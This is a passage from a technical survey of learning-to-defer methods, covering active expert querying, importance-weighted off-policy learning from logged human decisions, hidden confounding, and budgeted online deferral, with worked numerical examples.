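Analyst 1 is better at both simple and complex alerts. If the simple alerts arrive first and each goes to the best available analyst, they use up analyst 1's capacity. Analyst 2 then gets all the complex alerts, and the two analysts make 45 errors in total. The reverse assignment leads to 20 errors. Adding a penalty for each alert sent to analyst 1 would produce this assignment one alert at a time, provided the penalty is between 0.05 and 0.30 errors. With a smaller penalty, analyst 1 would still get the simple alerts, and with a larger one, analyst 2 would get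 the complex alerts.

The assignment step needs only an estimated cost for each possible decision-maker, so a fixed predictor can be treated as another analyst, with as much capacity as the bank allows. The weak point is estimating these costs from so few decisions per analyst. With 10,000 past alerts and 50 analysts, each analyst has about 200 decisions on record, and one who is right 90 per cent of the time has made only about 20 mistakes. A new analyst has no record. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) criticises the approach because it may require an unrealistic number of annotations.

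### Choosing which answers to ask for

In the work described so far, chance or routine determined which cases the expert had answered. A learner that can choose the cases should ask about those where the expert's answer is hard to predict. *Active learning* is the study of such choices, and Charusaie and colleagues applied it to deferral in 2022.

Their algorithm, Disagreement on Disagreements, starts with a family $\mathcal D$ of candidate rules, each of which specifies the cases on which the expert errs. It assumes that one of them is exactly right. In every round it does the following:

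1. It draws cases at random until it has $k$ on which at least two of the remaining rules disagree.
2. It asks the expert about these $k$ cases only.
3. It discards every rule that any of the answers contradicts.

After the last round, the algorithm can use any remaining rule to fill in the expert's results on a large labelled dataset. It then fits a classifier and a rejector to the completed data.

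The reduction in questions is easiest to see if the expert is right below some point on a scale from 0 to 1 and wrong above it. After ten answers at random positions, the stretch that could still contain that point covers about 17 per cent of the scale on average. If each question instead falls at random within the remaining stretch, each answer shortens it by a third on average, and ten answers leave less than 2 per cent.

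Charusaie and colleagues prove that, to bring the system's error down to $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of expert answers needed is of order

$$d\,\Theta\,\log\!\Big(\frac{\Theta}{\delta}\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)\log\frac1\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal D$ and $\Theta$, the disagreement coefficient, measures how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks as the remaining rules approach the right one. They contrast the dependence on $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with their earlier result for randomly chosen answers, which grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. But the earlier result doesn't assume that a perfect rule exists. Under that assumption, random answers need only about $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. For an error of 1 per cent, and leaving out the constants, the fair comparison is between 5 and 100, not between 5 and 10,000.

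The assumption is also strong. In the example with three types, the expert is right on 90 per cent of type B, and the rejector's input doesn't show which 90 per cent. The first right answer on type B eliminates every rule under which the expert errs there, and the first wrong answer eliminates all the others, so no rule is left. The algorithm as stated therefore works only for experts whose mistakes are fully predictable from the rejector's input. Charusaie and colleagues expect that it can be extended to other experts.

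They tested the algorithm only on simulated data with one input between 0 and 1. When the input was above 0.3, the label was always 1 and the expert was always wrong; below 0.3, the label was a coin flip and the expert was always right. On average over 1,000 repetitions, the algorithm needed fewer expert answers to reach a similar error than either separate or joint training did.

In this setting the classifier and rejector are trained together at the end, but the choice of questions depends only on the expert. With a fixed predictor, the questioning stage can stay the same and the last stage can fit only the rejector. However, some questions would be wasted on cases where no answer could change the decision. If the predictor is right on 97 per cent of some group and each consultation adds a penalty of 0.05, even a perfect expert isn't worth consulting for that group. A learner that takes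 the predictor into account could skip all such groups.

### Several experts, at most one question per case

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a perfect rule and allows several experts. The main version of its method is for a fixed predictor, which it counts as one of the $n_e$ experts. The method trains a router, a rejector that chooses among the experts.

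The learner goes through the labelled cases one at a time and keeps a set of candidate routers. For each case, it picks one expert $k$ at random, with equal chances. It then asks that expert with probability

$$p_k=\max_{r,r'}\big[\ell(r,x,k)-\ell(r',x,k)\big],$$

where $r$ and $r'$ range over the remaining routers and $\ell(r,x,k)$ is the surrogate loss of router $r$ if expert $k$ is the right choice, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If all remaining routers give expert $k$ nearly the same score on this case, an answer would hardly help to choose between them, and the learner rarely asks.

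The learner then gives each answer an importance weight of $n_e/p_k$, the inverse of the probability of obtaining it. Finally, it drops routers whose weighted loss exceeds the lowest by more than a margin that shrinks as cases accumulate.

The predictor's answers are practically free, so it makes little sense to draw the predictor as often as any human. With one human and one predictor, half of the draws go to the predictor. A simple change would be to record the predictor's result every time and apply the rule only to the human.

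#### What the guarantees promise

With high probability, the final router's surrogate loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most twice the margin. With two experts, 2,048 candidate routers and 95 per cent confidence, twice the margin is still about 0.35 on a loss scale of 0 to 1 after 100,000 cases, so the guarantee becomes informative only with very large datasets.

A second theorem limits the expected number of questions over $T$ cases to

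$$4\,\theta K\Big(\mathcal E^*T+O\big((n_e+1)\sqrt{T\log(|\mathcal R|T/\delta)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is a disagreement coefficient, $K$ depends on the shape of the surrogate, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate routers and $\mathcal E^*$ is the lowest surrogate loss that any of them achieves. If $\mathcal E^*$ is zero, the number of questions grows only as the square root of the number of cases $T$, up to logarithmic factors, and a refined proof reduces this to logarithmic growth. If $\mathcal E^*$ isn't zero, the first term grows in proportion to $T$, as the number of questions would if the expert were asked every time.

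In ordinary deferral problems $\mathcal E^*$ won't be close to zero. When two experts are both right, lowering one's term in the surrogate raises the other's, and with the logistic loss their sum before scaling is at least $2\log 2\approx1.39$ for every router. So $\mathcal E^*$ can be small only if the predictor and the expert are hardly ever right on the same case. In the example with types A, B and C, they are both right on at least 70 per cent of cases.

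#### What the experiments measured

DeSalvo and colleagues tested the method on ten public datasets, choosing routers from 2,048 or 4,096 logistic regressions. They used no trained predictors as experts. Instead, they simulated one expert per class, which was always right on that class and guessed on all others. The method was about as accurate as that of Mao and colleagues, which requires every expert's answer on every case.

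On the two-class datasets, the text reports a 35 to 40 per cent reduction in queries. That must be the share of queries that remained, because asking at most one of two experts already removes half, and the introduction says that queries fell to below 40 per cent. This share works out at 0.7 to 0.8 queries per case, so the query rule skipped only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. The rest of the saving came from the limit of one query per case. On the letter-recognition dataset, which has 26 classes and therefore 26 experts, that limit alone removes 96 per cent of queries. A learner that asked one random expert about every case would show how much the query rule adds, but the experiments don't include one.

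#### The noise from importance weighting

Importance weighting is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, calculated the size of this effect for a related problem, in which the experts are fixed and the router also decides what extra information an expert receives. Training data include the result of each piece of information only for some cases. Let $\rho$ be the chance of observing a result, $Z$ the error (0 or 1), $\bar c$ the average cost and $C$ an upper limit on the cost that the loss uses as a constant. With $n$ cases, the variance of the estimated cost is

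$$\frac1n\left[\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}{\rho}+\Big(\frac1\rho-1\Big)(C-\bar c)^2\right].$$

The second term is present even if the expert never errs, because the estimate varies with the number of results received. The same arithmetic applies to missing expert answers. If an expert is wrong on 10 per cent of 1,000 cases and answers a random tenth of them, with no fees and $C=1.1$, the weighted estimate of the expert's error rate has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The plain average over the 100 answers has a standard deviation of 3 points.

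Montreuil and colleagues reduce the noise by using a reference whose result is available for every case. They estimate an option's error rate separately for cases the reference gets right and cases it gets wrong. If the option is wrong on 10 per cent of the cases the reference gets right and 60 per cent of those it gets wrong, and the reference is wrong on 20 per cent of all cases, the option's overall error rate is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.6=0.2$. A fixed predictor could be the reference for a human expert, since its result is known wherever there is a true label. Their experiments cover only missing information, so it is an open question how well this works for missing expert answers.

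### When choosing answers is a bandit problem

A learner that asks only one expert about each case gets something very like bandit feedback, but DeSalvo and colleagues give three arguments that a bandit formulation doesn't fit their problem.

A bandit algorithm is designed to maximize total reward while it learns, whereas here only the finished router matters. In the example, once a bandit algorithm has learned how good the expert is on type B, it will keep sending type B cases to the expert because they earn high reward. After several hundred answers on type B, another one barely improves the router. An answer on type C would be more useful if the expert's accuracy there is still uncertain, even though the expert does badly on that type.

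Second, a gambler has to play a machine in every round, so $T$ rounds mean $T$ queries, whereas in budgeted training the learner can skip a case without using any of its budget. If "ask nobody" were added as another machine, the learner couldn't observe its payout, which would depend on what the learner would have found out by asking.

The third reason is that the obvious reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, leads the algorithm to favour accurate experts rather than the most useful queries, which are those that eliminate the most candidate routers. How many a query eliminates depends on what the learner already knows, so the same answer can be valuable early on and worthless later.

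The argument is convincing for bandit algorithms that maximise reward as they learn. The first objection doesn't apply to *pure exploration*, the part of bandit theory where only the quality of the final choice counts, but the other two still do. DeSalvo and colleagues also object to the specific model in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*. It assumes that the single expert's performance and the predictor's performance each follow a generalised linear model, which is a fixed transformation of a weighted sum of the inputs. They consider this too restrictive for experts such as large language models, and extending the approach to several experts isn't straightforward.

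All three objections depend on training being separate from use. They no longer apply if every case needs a decision when it arrives, asking the expert means handing over the case, and mistakes made while learning count as much as later ones. Dang and colleagues make the same distinction, contrasting batch methods for scarce expert answers with their own setting, where cases come in sequence and the learner gets only bandit feedback. In that setting, the learner also can't check the predictor's result on a case before acting, because it hasn't seen the true label. A hospital has a budgeted training problem if it questions its new radiologist about old images, but a bandit problem if it learns about her only through the patients it sends to her.

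## Learning from records of past human decisions and their outcomes

A hospital can check a new radiologist's answers against the diagnoses recorded for old images. It has no correct answer to check a doctor's choice between two drugs against, because the patient's record shows only how she did on the drug she received. Gao and colleagues trained a rejector on records of such human decisions.

The predictor in this setting recommends an action, and researchers call it a *policy*. The policy chooses action $a$ in case $x$ with probability $\pi(a\mid x)$, and the reward that follows, $v$, is between 0 and 1. The probability that the humans chose $a$ is the *propensity*, $\pi_0(a\mid x)$.

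### Estimating the predictor's reward

The rejector has to compare the humans' reward with the reward the predictor would have earned, although the predictor never acted. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ on cases like $x$, the predictor's value is

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)\Big].$$

The records contain the actions in the humans' proportions, not the predictor's. Multiplying and dividing each term by the propensity corrects for this:

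$$V(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mu(x,a)\Big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,v_i.$$

The middle expression is an average over actions that humans took, so the $n$ records can estimate it. The fraction is the importance weight.

Suppose a rejector receives the same input for 100 past cases, and a fixed predictor recommends action A for all of them. Humans chose A in 20 cases and succeeded in 12 of them. In the other 80 they chose something else and succeeded in 56. The propensity of A is 0.2, so each reward from A counts five times. The other 80 records get a weight of zero. The predictor's estimated success rate is therefore $12\times5/100$, or 60 per cent.

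One usually has to estimate the propensities too, and Gao and colleagues do this with a separate model trained on the records. If that model estimated the propensity of A as 0.1, the weights would double to 10 and the predictor's estimated success rate would be 120 per cent.

The rejector then maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[r(x_i)\,(v_i-c)+(1-r(x_i))\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,v_i\Big],$$

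where $\hat\pi_0$ is the estimated propensity and $r(x)$ is a probability of deferring during training. The table shows what each record in the example contributes with a deferral cost of 0.3.

| Record | Number | If deferred | If kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chose A and succeeded | 12 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Human chose A and failed | 8 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Human chose another action and succeeded | 56 | 0.7 | 0 |
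| Human chose another action and failed | 24 | −0.3 | 0 |

Deferring all 100 cases earns 38 and keeping them earns 60, so the rejector should keep them. With a deferral cost of 0.05, deferring would earn 63 and would be better. This comparison is the optimal rule with rewards in place of losses. If the propensity were wrongly taken to be 0.1, keeping would appear to earn 120, and the rejector would keep these cases even if consultations were free.

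This method needs only API access to the predictor, because it involves running the predictor on past cases and checking where its predictions agree with the human decisions.

### The noise in the estimate

Estimating the humans' success rate requires no weights, because the records contain their results directly. The weighted estimate of the predictor's success rate is much noisier: with 100 cases like those in the example, its standard deviation is about 16 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the estimate of the humans' rate. The two success rates differ by only 8 points.

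The estimate is even noisier for actions that humans rarely chose. If they had chosen A only 1 per cent of the time, each reward for A would be multiplied by 100, and even 10,000 similar cases would leave a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cap the weights at 10, which in this example reduces the standard deviation to less than 1 point but also reduces the average estimate from 60 per cent to 6 per cent. When rewards can't be negative, a cap can only lower the predictor's estimated reward, so it pushes the rejector towards deferring when the predictor recommends an action humans rarely took.

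Another remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. In the first example, this gives 12 successes out of 20 whether the estimated propensity is 0.2 or 0.1. This remedy works only if the propensity estimates are off by the same factor everywhere, which is unlikely when some kinds of cases are rarer than others.

### Experiments with converted datasets

Real records lack the results of untaken actions, so Gao and colleagues created decision records from datasets in which each case has one or more correct labels. A simulated or real human picked one label as the action, and the reward was 1 if that label was correct and 0 otherwise. For each case, the training data included only the chosen action and its reward. Gao and colleagues kept the full labels to score the finished system.

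They used Scene, a set of 2,407 images with six possible labels, and TMC, a set of 28,596 texts with 22 possible labels. They divided the cases at random among three simulated experts. In one version, the experts were models, each trained on a different 30 per cent of the data with full labels. In the other, the experts chose correctly with a probability of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, regardless of the case. The researchers also used crowdworkers' answers for 695 images (MLC) and 1,000 passages from biomedical papers (Focus).

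The table gives total reward on the test cases, after subtracting the deferral cost. The fixed algorithm is a policy the researchers trained on the records and then left unchanged.

| Data | Deferral cost | Humans alone | Algorithm alone | Fixed algorithm with rejector | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, modelled experts | 0.3 | 341.3 | 376.3 | 379.2 | 423.3 |
| Scene, random errors | 0.3 | 294.8 | 358.1 | 364.7 | 391.9 |
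| TMC, modelled experts | 0.3 | 4,919.5 | 5,543.7 | 5,642.9 | 5,736.1 |
| TMC, random errors | 0.3 | 3,435.1 | 4,438.1 | 4,361.5 | 4,513.6 |
| MLC, crowdworkers | 0.3 | 53.8 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 79.2 |
| Focus, crowdworkers | 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 231.5 | 250.3 |
| Focus, crowdworkers | 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 231.0 | 239.7 |

On Scene with modelled experts, the rejector added 2.9 to the fixed algorithm's reward, while joint training added 47. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023), a longer paper, reports significance tests for these results. Adding a rejector to the fixed algorithm made a significant difference only on MLC. On TMC, even joint training wasn't significantly better than the algorithm alone, although the 2021 paper describes joint training's advantage on the simulated data as significant.

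The MLC result comes from a network with only two hidden units. With eight units, the algorithm alone reached 77.7, slightly more than the two-unit network with a rejector. Adding a rejector to the eight-unit network raised this to 86.3, and joint training raised it to 86.4. The difference between fixed and joint training fell from 2.1 to 0.1, but the rejector still added 8.6.

The results on Focus without a deferral cost show a failure unrelated to fixing the predictor. Sending every case to a crowdworker would have earned 250.3, but the system with the rejector earned 231.5, almost exactly what the algorithm earned alone. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues trained the algorithm and the rejector on the same records. If the algorithm has learned to repeat the human actions that earned a reward, it gets a weight of at least 1 on those records, because no propensity exceeds 1. Deferring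 them earns at most 1. Deferring therefore never looks better on the training data, even if the algorithm does much worse on new cases. This may not be the whole explanation, because the jointly trained system learned to defer from the same records.

#### Choosing among several people

Gao and colleagues also trained a version that chooses which person to defer to. Each record shows only the work of the person who handled the case, so the humans' rewards need weights too. With five equally likely workers, each reward counts five times. On Focus without a deferral cost, this version earned 270.4 and never used the weakest worker. But sending all 300 test cases to the best worker, who was right 93 per cent of the time, would have earned about 279.

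The printed formula for this version mistakenly divides the algorithm's reward by the probability that the worker received the case, which counts that reward once per worker. With five workers, a rejector trained this way would hardly ever defer, so the experiments probably used a corrected formula.

### Private knowledge

Importance weighting assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome. Statisticians call this assumption *ignorability* and such a factor a *hidden confounder*. Deferring to a doctor often makes sense because she knows something about her patients that isn't in the records, but her use of that knowledge in past decisions violates the assumption.

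A doctor might see 200 patients whose records look alike. Half are severely ill, and she can tell which by talking to them. She gives a drug to 90 per cent of the severe cases and 10 per cent of the mild ones.

| | Received the drug | Of these, recovered | No drug | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | 54 | 10 | 2 |
| Mild | 10 | 8 | 90 | 81 |
| As recorded | 100 | 62 | 100 | 83 |

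The rejector has only the last row, where patients appear to do better without the drug because most of those who went without it were only mildly ill. Suppose a fixed predictor never recommends the drug. Each propensity is 0.5, so the weighted estimate of the predictor's recovery rate is 83 per cent. Since 72.5 per cent of the doctor's patients recovered, the rejector assigns all 200 patients to the predictor. But without the drug, 20 per cent of severe cases and 90 per cent of mild cases recover, so the recovery rate would actually fall to 55 per cent.

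With logged data, the doctor's private knowledge biases the estimate for the predictor but not the estimate for the doctor. Full feedback would prevent this bias because the data would show the result of both actions for every patient. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and assume that their experts have no extra information.

That assumption also limits what deferral can achieve. If the records contain everything relevant, an algorithm that always picks the best action for $x$ does at least as well as any human on every kind of case. Humans can then help only where the algorithm doesn't pick the best action, which is consistent with the smaller gains with the larger network on MLC.

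Some of the experiments seem to violate the assumption. The simulated experts with random errors choose based on the true labels, and the crowdworkers looked at the images themselves. Suppose labels A and B are equally likely to be correct given the recorded features, and an expert picks the correct one 80 per cent of the time. A is then correct in 80 per cent of the cases where she picks it. A policy that always picks A would therefore have an estimated accuracy of 80 per cent, although its true accuracy is 50 per cent. This may also have contributed to the rejector's failure on Focus.

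### Actions that humans never took

The weights also require that humans took every relevant action at least occasionally. An airline agent may never offer double the fare to a passenger with a short delay, so the records contain no evidence of what such an offer would achieve. An untried action adds nothing to the weighted sum, as if its reward were zero, and more records of the same kind don't help.

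Gao and colleagues (2023) suggest treating unanimous human choices as correct and giving the untried alternative the worst possible reward. Ordinary weighting already does this when the worst reward is zero. When mistakes have negative rewards, however, ordinary weighting still values an untried action at zero, which makes it look better than a known mistake. Gao and colleagues prove that, with correct propensities and enough data, the bias from their approach is no larger than the loss from the humans' unanimous mistakes.

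Their data give some support for trusting unanimity. For each of 1,471 Twitter posts that crowdworkers had checked for hate speech, they estimated the propensity of each decision, meaning the probability that the workers would make it. The average reward was 0.478 out of a possible 0.5 on posts where one decision had a propensity above 0.99, and 0.038 on posts where neither had a propensity above 0.6.

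With half of the posts used for training, the change raised the algorithm's total reward on the rest from 92.4 to 152.0. The fixed algorithm with a rejector had the same two totals, so the whole gain came from a better algorithm, not deferral. If the predictor can't be retrained, one can still apply the change to the rejector's objective, which then favours deferring whenever the predictor contradicts a unanimous human practice.

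### When the future differs from the records

Like CoDoC, the method relies on people deciding deferred cases as they did before. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) lists two defining assumptions of learning to defer, one of which is that the human is fixed and does not learn. Gao and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because their experts never interact with the algorithm. But sorting the cases can by itself change how people work, as it did for the German radiologists whose examinations an AI had tagged. Staff also leave, and the records contain nothing about their replacements.

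Once the system is running, humans decide only the deferred cases, so the new records no longer represent all cases. Gao and colleagues note that retraining on the old and new records together would need more careful weighting.

The cases can also change, so Gao and colleagues added a detector that sends unusual cases straight to a human. They trained a system on handwritten digits and tested it on digits from street photographs, with simulated humans and a deferral penalty of 0.05. The reward was 6,083 for the algorithm alone, 19,807 for the fixed algorithm with a rejector, and 43,066 for the humans. The jointly trained system with the detector also reached 43,066 because, after tuning on some of the new data, the detector sent every case to the humans, which was the right decision here.

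### Allowing for unrecorded factors

Without any limit on hidden confounding, the records would say almost nothing about an untried decision. Several later methods therefore assume a limit. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that a human takes an action given the recorded information, and $e(x,u)$ the probability given an unrecorded factor $u$ as well. The *marginal sensitivity model* assumes that

$$\frac1\Lambda\ \le\ \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))}\ \le\ \Lambda,$$

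so knowing $u$ changes the odds of the action by at most a factor of $\Lambda$. With $\Lambda=1$ there is no hidden confounding. With $\Lambda=2$ and a recorded propensity of 0.2, the true propensity lies between about 0.11 and 0.33, and the importance weight can be anything from 3 to 9 instead of exactly 5.

Gao and Yin (2025), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, extended the 2021 method by training the policy and the rejector for the worst combination of weights within the allowed range. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, object that a policy trained this way still learns mainly from cases where it agrees with the past decision. They prefer to calculate, for each action, the lowest and highest average outcome that the records and $\Lambda$ allow.

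In the example with 200 patients, the doctor's knowledge changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 9. With $\Lambda=9$, the recovery rate could be anywhere from 46 to 91 per cent if nobody receives the drug, and from 34 to 79 per cent if everyone does. The true rates, 55 and 70 per cent, lie inside these ranges. Since the ranges overlap, we can't tell from the records which action is better.

The simplest rule is to defer in exactly these cases. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) used a version that also widens the range where there are few similar past cases. In a test that hid one variable in a standard dataset, the error rate on the remaining cases fell as the share of deferred cases rose. The test dropped the deferred cases, so it didn't measure whether an expert would have done better on them.

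The rule depends heavily on $\Lambda$, which we can't determine from the data. With $\Lambda=2$, the range is 75 to 87 per cent without the drug and 47 to 72 per cent with it. The ranges no longer overlap, so the rule withholds the drug, which is the worst option.

#### Including the expert's results

Ghoummaid and Shalit point out that comparing ranges doesn't take into account how well the expert does. Their method, CARED, gives every option a cost and learns to choose the cheapest. Write $Y^-(x,a)$ and $Y^+(x,a)$ for the two ends of the range for action $a$, where the only other action is $1-a$. The costs of taking action $a$, and of deferring a case in which the expert chose $a_i$ with result $v_i$, are

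$$C(x,a)=Y^+(x,1-a)-Y^-(x,a),\qquad C_{\text{defer}}=Y^-(x,1-a_i)-v_i.$$

The cost of an action is the most that choosing it could lose compared with the alternative. The cost of deferring compares the expert's actual result with a pessimistic estimate for the action she rejected. In the example with $\Lambda=2$, withholding the drug has a cost of −0.03 and deferring has an average cost of −0.12, so CARED correctly defers even though $\Lambda$ is too small. Ghoummaid and Shalit also offer a version that uses $Y^+$ instead of $Y^-$ in the cost of deferring, which leads to fewer deferrals. In the example, this raises the cost of deferring to 0.07, so CARED would withhold the drug.

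CARED learns the actions and the deferrals together, but its costs are defined for any action. With a fixed predictor, one could therefore train the rejector alone, to compare the cost of the recommended action with the cost of deferring. The cost of deferring doesn't include a fee for each consultation, so any such fee would have to be added. Ghoummaid and Shalit mention that one can tune $\Lambda$ to reach a desired deferral rate, but $\Lambda$ then no longer represents a belief about how strong the hidden factors are.

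Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, criticise CARED for using the individual result $v_i$, which depends partly on luck. They go back to using the ranges, and train a model to defer with a probability that depends on how much the ranges overlap. In the example with $\Lambda=9$, the ranges together cover 56 points and share 33 of them. Using the overlap makes the training target more stable, but the target still doesn't directly account for the expert's skill. Even if the doctor had tossed a coin for each patient, a large assumed $\Lambda$ would produce overlapping ranges, and the model would send patients to her.

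Both papers report better results than earlier methods, and Ghoummaid and Shalit's comparison includes Gao and Yin's method. All the tests use at least partly simulated data, so they can't show how large $\Lambda$ needs to be for real doctors or judges.

### Too few records, and decisions in sequence

Even without hidden factors, there may be too few records to tell which action is better. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a method that finds all policies with nearly the best estimated reward and abstains where they disagree. If the propensities are known, its expected shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. The method gives abstaining a fixed value slightly above that of a random guess, so it doesn't learn where a particular expert is strong.

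For unknown propensities, the paper uses a *doubly robust* estimate, which starts from a model's prediction of the reward and uses the weighted records to correct its errors. In the example with action A, suppose the model predicts a success rate of 60 per cent. The errors on the 12 successes and 8 failures cancel, so the estimate stays at 60 per cent even if the propensity is wrongly set to 0.1. With the correct propensity, its standard deviation is about 11 percentage points instead of 16. The estimate is right on average if either the reward model or the propensities are correct, but a hidden confounder can make both wrong.

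Many medical decisions also come in sequence, and a drug given today affects tomorrow's options. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) adds deferral to a given treatment policy by comparing deferring to the doctor now with deferring one step later. The system estimates the probability that waiting would make the result worse by more than the deferral cost, and defers now if that probability exceeds a safety threshold. Because the comparison includes later consequences, the system can hand over a patient before the policy's recommendations cause visible harm.

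## Deciding case by case with a limited budget for human decisions

Gao and colleagues' rejector learns from records of past human decisions. An organisation without such records has to learn while it handles real cases, which *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) calls a cold start. It can also usually pay for only a limited number of human decisions. Reid and colleagues (2024) study both conditions together in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, for a trained model that stays fixed.

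Cases arrive one at a time, $T$ in all. The learner is given $T$ and its total budget $B$ at the start. For each case $x_t$, it either uses the model's answer, which leaves the budget unchanged, or requests a human decision, which reduces the budget by $c_t$, a number between 0 and 1. This number can vary, for example because some cases take longer. Once the budget runs out, the model decides every remaining case.

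A deferral is therefore worth making only if it gains more than spending the same money on a later case the learner hasn't seen yet. The budget in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) limits how often the learner gets feedback about language models, not how often it uses them.

### Regret

A learner that starts without data will make mistakes, and *regret* measures what they cost. It is the total reward of a comparison policy minus the learner's own:

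$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{\pi^*(x_t)}-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{a_t,t}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\le B.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the comparison policy, $a_t$ is the learner's action, and the reward $r$ could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In this version, human decisions use up the budget but don't reduce the reward.

It matters how fast regret grows with the number of cases, $T$. In the example with types A, B and C, a rejector that never tries the expert on type B adds 450 to its regret every ten thousand cases, so its regret reaches 4,500 after a hundred thousand. If regret instead grows with the square root of $T$, a learner with a regret of 450 after ten thousand cases has a regret of about 1,420 after a hundred thousand, and its average regret per case falls from 0.045 to 0.014.

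### What the learner observes

Reid and colleagues consider bandit feedback and a richer form they call full information, in which the learner also sees how the model would have done on the cases the human decides. An investment firm can often work this out from market data if its own trades are too small to move prices.

The name "full information" is slightly misleading, because the human's result stays hidden whenever the model decides. The learner gets this richer feedback when the truth comes out no matter who decided, as with a weather forecast. An organisation can then let humans decide at first and check the model's answers in the background, for as long as the budget lasts.

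### The algorithm

The algorithm adapts one that Agrawal and Devanur (2015), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, designed for linear rewards and any number of actions and resources. It chooses at random for an initial period. After that, it does the following for every case:

1. It estimates the model's reward, the human's reward and the human's cost from the results so far.
2. It replaces these estimates with the most favourable values that the data still allow.
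3. It subtracts a charge for the human's cost from the human's reward, then chooses whichever action has the higher score.
4. It raises the price of human decisions if it has just spent more than its average allowance, and lowers the price otherwise.

#### Optimistic estimates

The first step uses generalised linear models. The expected reward of action $a$ is $\mu(x^\top\theta_a)$, where $\theta_a$ is a list of unknown weights and $\mu$ is either the identity or the logistic function. The human's cost has a model of the same form.

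A learner that acted on these estimates directly could give up on the human after a few unlucky results. The second step prevents this by using an *upper confidence bound*, the highest reward that is still plausible:

$$\mu\Big(x^\top\hat\theta_a+\beta\sqrt{x^\top M_a^{-1}x}\Big),\qquad M_a=\sum_{s} x_s x_s^\top .$$

The sum runs over past cases for which the learner saw the result of action $a$. The second term inside the brackets is a bonus that is large when few of those cases resemble $x$. For the human's cost, the algorithm subtracts the bonus instead.

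If the input shows only the type of case and $\mu$ is the identity, the bonus is $\beta/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of results for that type. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the expert appears to be right on 70 per cent of type B after 25 deferrals. The bonus is 20 points, so the learner treats the expert's accuracy as 90 per cent and keeps deferring. On types A and C, the true loss from each deferral is 10 points, including the deferral cost of 0.05. The learner stops deferring these types once the bonus falls below 10 points, which takes about 100 deferrals of each type if we ignore the model's own bonus. Random exploration at a rate of 10 per cent would continue indefinitely, wasting about 350 deferrals on these types in every ten thousand cases.

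However, the theory requires a larger $\beta$. Reid and colleagues' formula gives about 4.6 for this example after ten thousand cases, at 95 per cent confidence. The learner would then need about 2,100 deferrals of each type, but only 1,000 of the ten thousand cases are type C. One alternative is to tune the bonus on validation data, as Montreuil and colleagues do in the experiments for *A Query Is Not a Commitment*.

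#### The price of human decisions

Write $\tilde r_h$ and $\tilde r_m$ for the optimistic rewards of human and model, and $\tilde c$ for the optimistic cost. The learner defers if

$$\tilde r_h-\lambda_t\,\tilde c>\tilde r_m,\qquad\text{where}\quad \lambda_t=\frac{T}{B}\,\gamma_t .$$

The term $\lambda_t\tilde c$ replaces the fixed deferral cost in the optimal rule. Because $\gamma_t$ lies between 0 and 1, $\lambda_t$ can't exceed $T/B$. Agrawal and Devanur estimate a suitable maximum for $\lambda_t$ from the first cases, but $T/B$ is always high enough because no case has a reward above 1.

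After each case, the algorithm compares its spending $c_t$ with the average allowance $B/T$ by calculating $g_t=\gamma_t(c_t-B/T)$. If the model decided the case, $c_t=0$. The algorithm then multiplies a running number $\alpha$ by $(1+\epsilon)^{g_t}$ if $g_t$ is positive and by $(1-\epsilon)^{-g_t}$ if it is negative, where $\epsilon=\sqrt{2/T}$, and sets the new $\gamma$ to $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$.

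Suppose there are 20 cases and a budget of 10, so the allowance is 0.5 per case and $\epsilon$ is about 0.316. The random period is over and $\alpha=0.5$, which makes $\gamma$ one third and the price 0.667. Several identical cases now arrive. The human would succeed with probability 0.95 and the model with probability 0.25, and each human decision uses 1 unit of the budget.

| Case | Price | Human's score | Model's score | Action | Budget left |
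|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.667 | 0.283 | 0.25 | defer | 9 |
| Second | 0.687 | 0.263 | 0.25 | defer | 8 |
| Third | 0.709 | 0.241 | 0.25 | keep | 8 |
| Fourth | 0.678 | 0.272 | 0.25 | defer | 7 |

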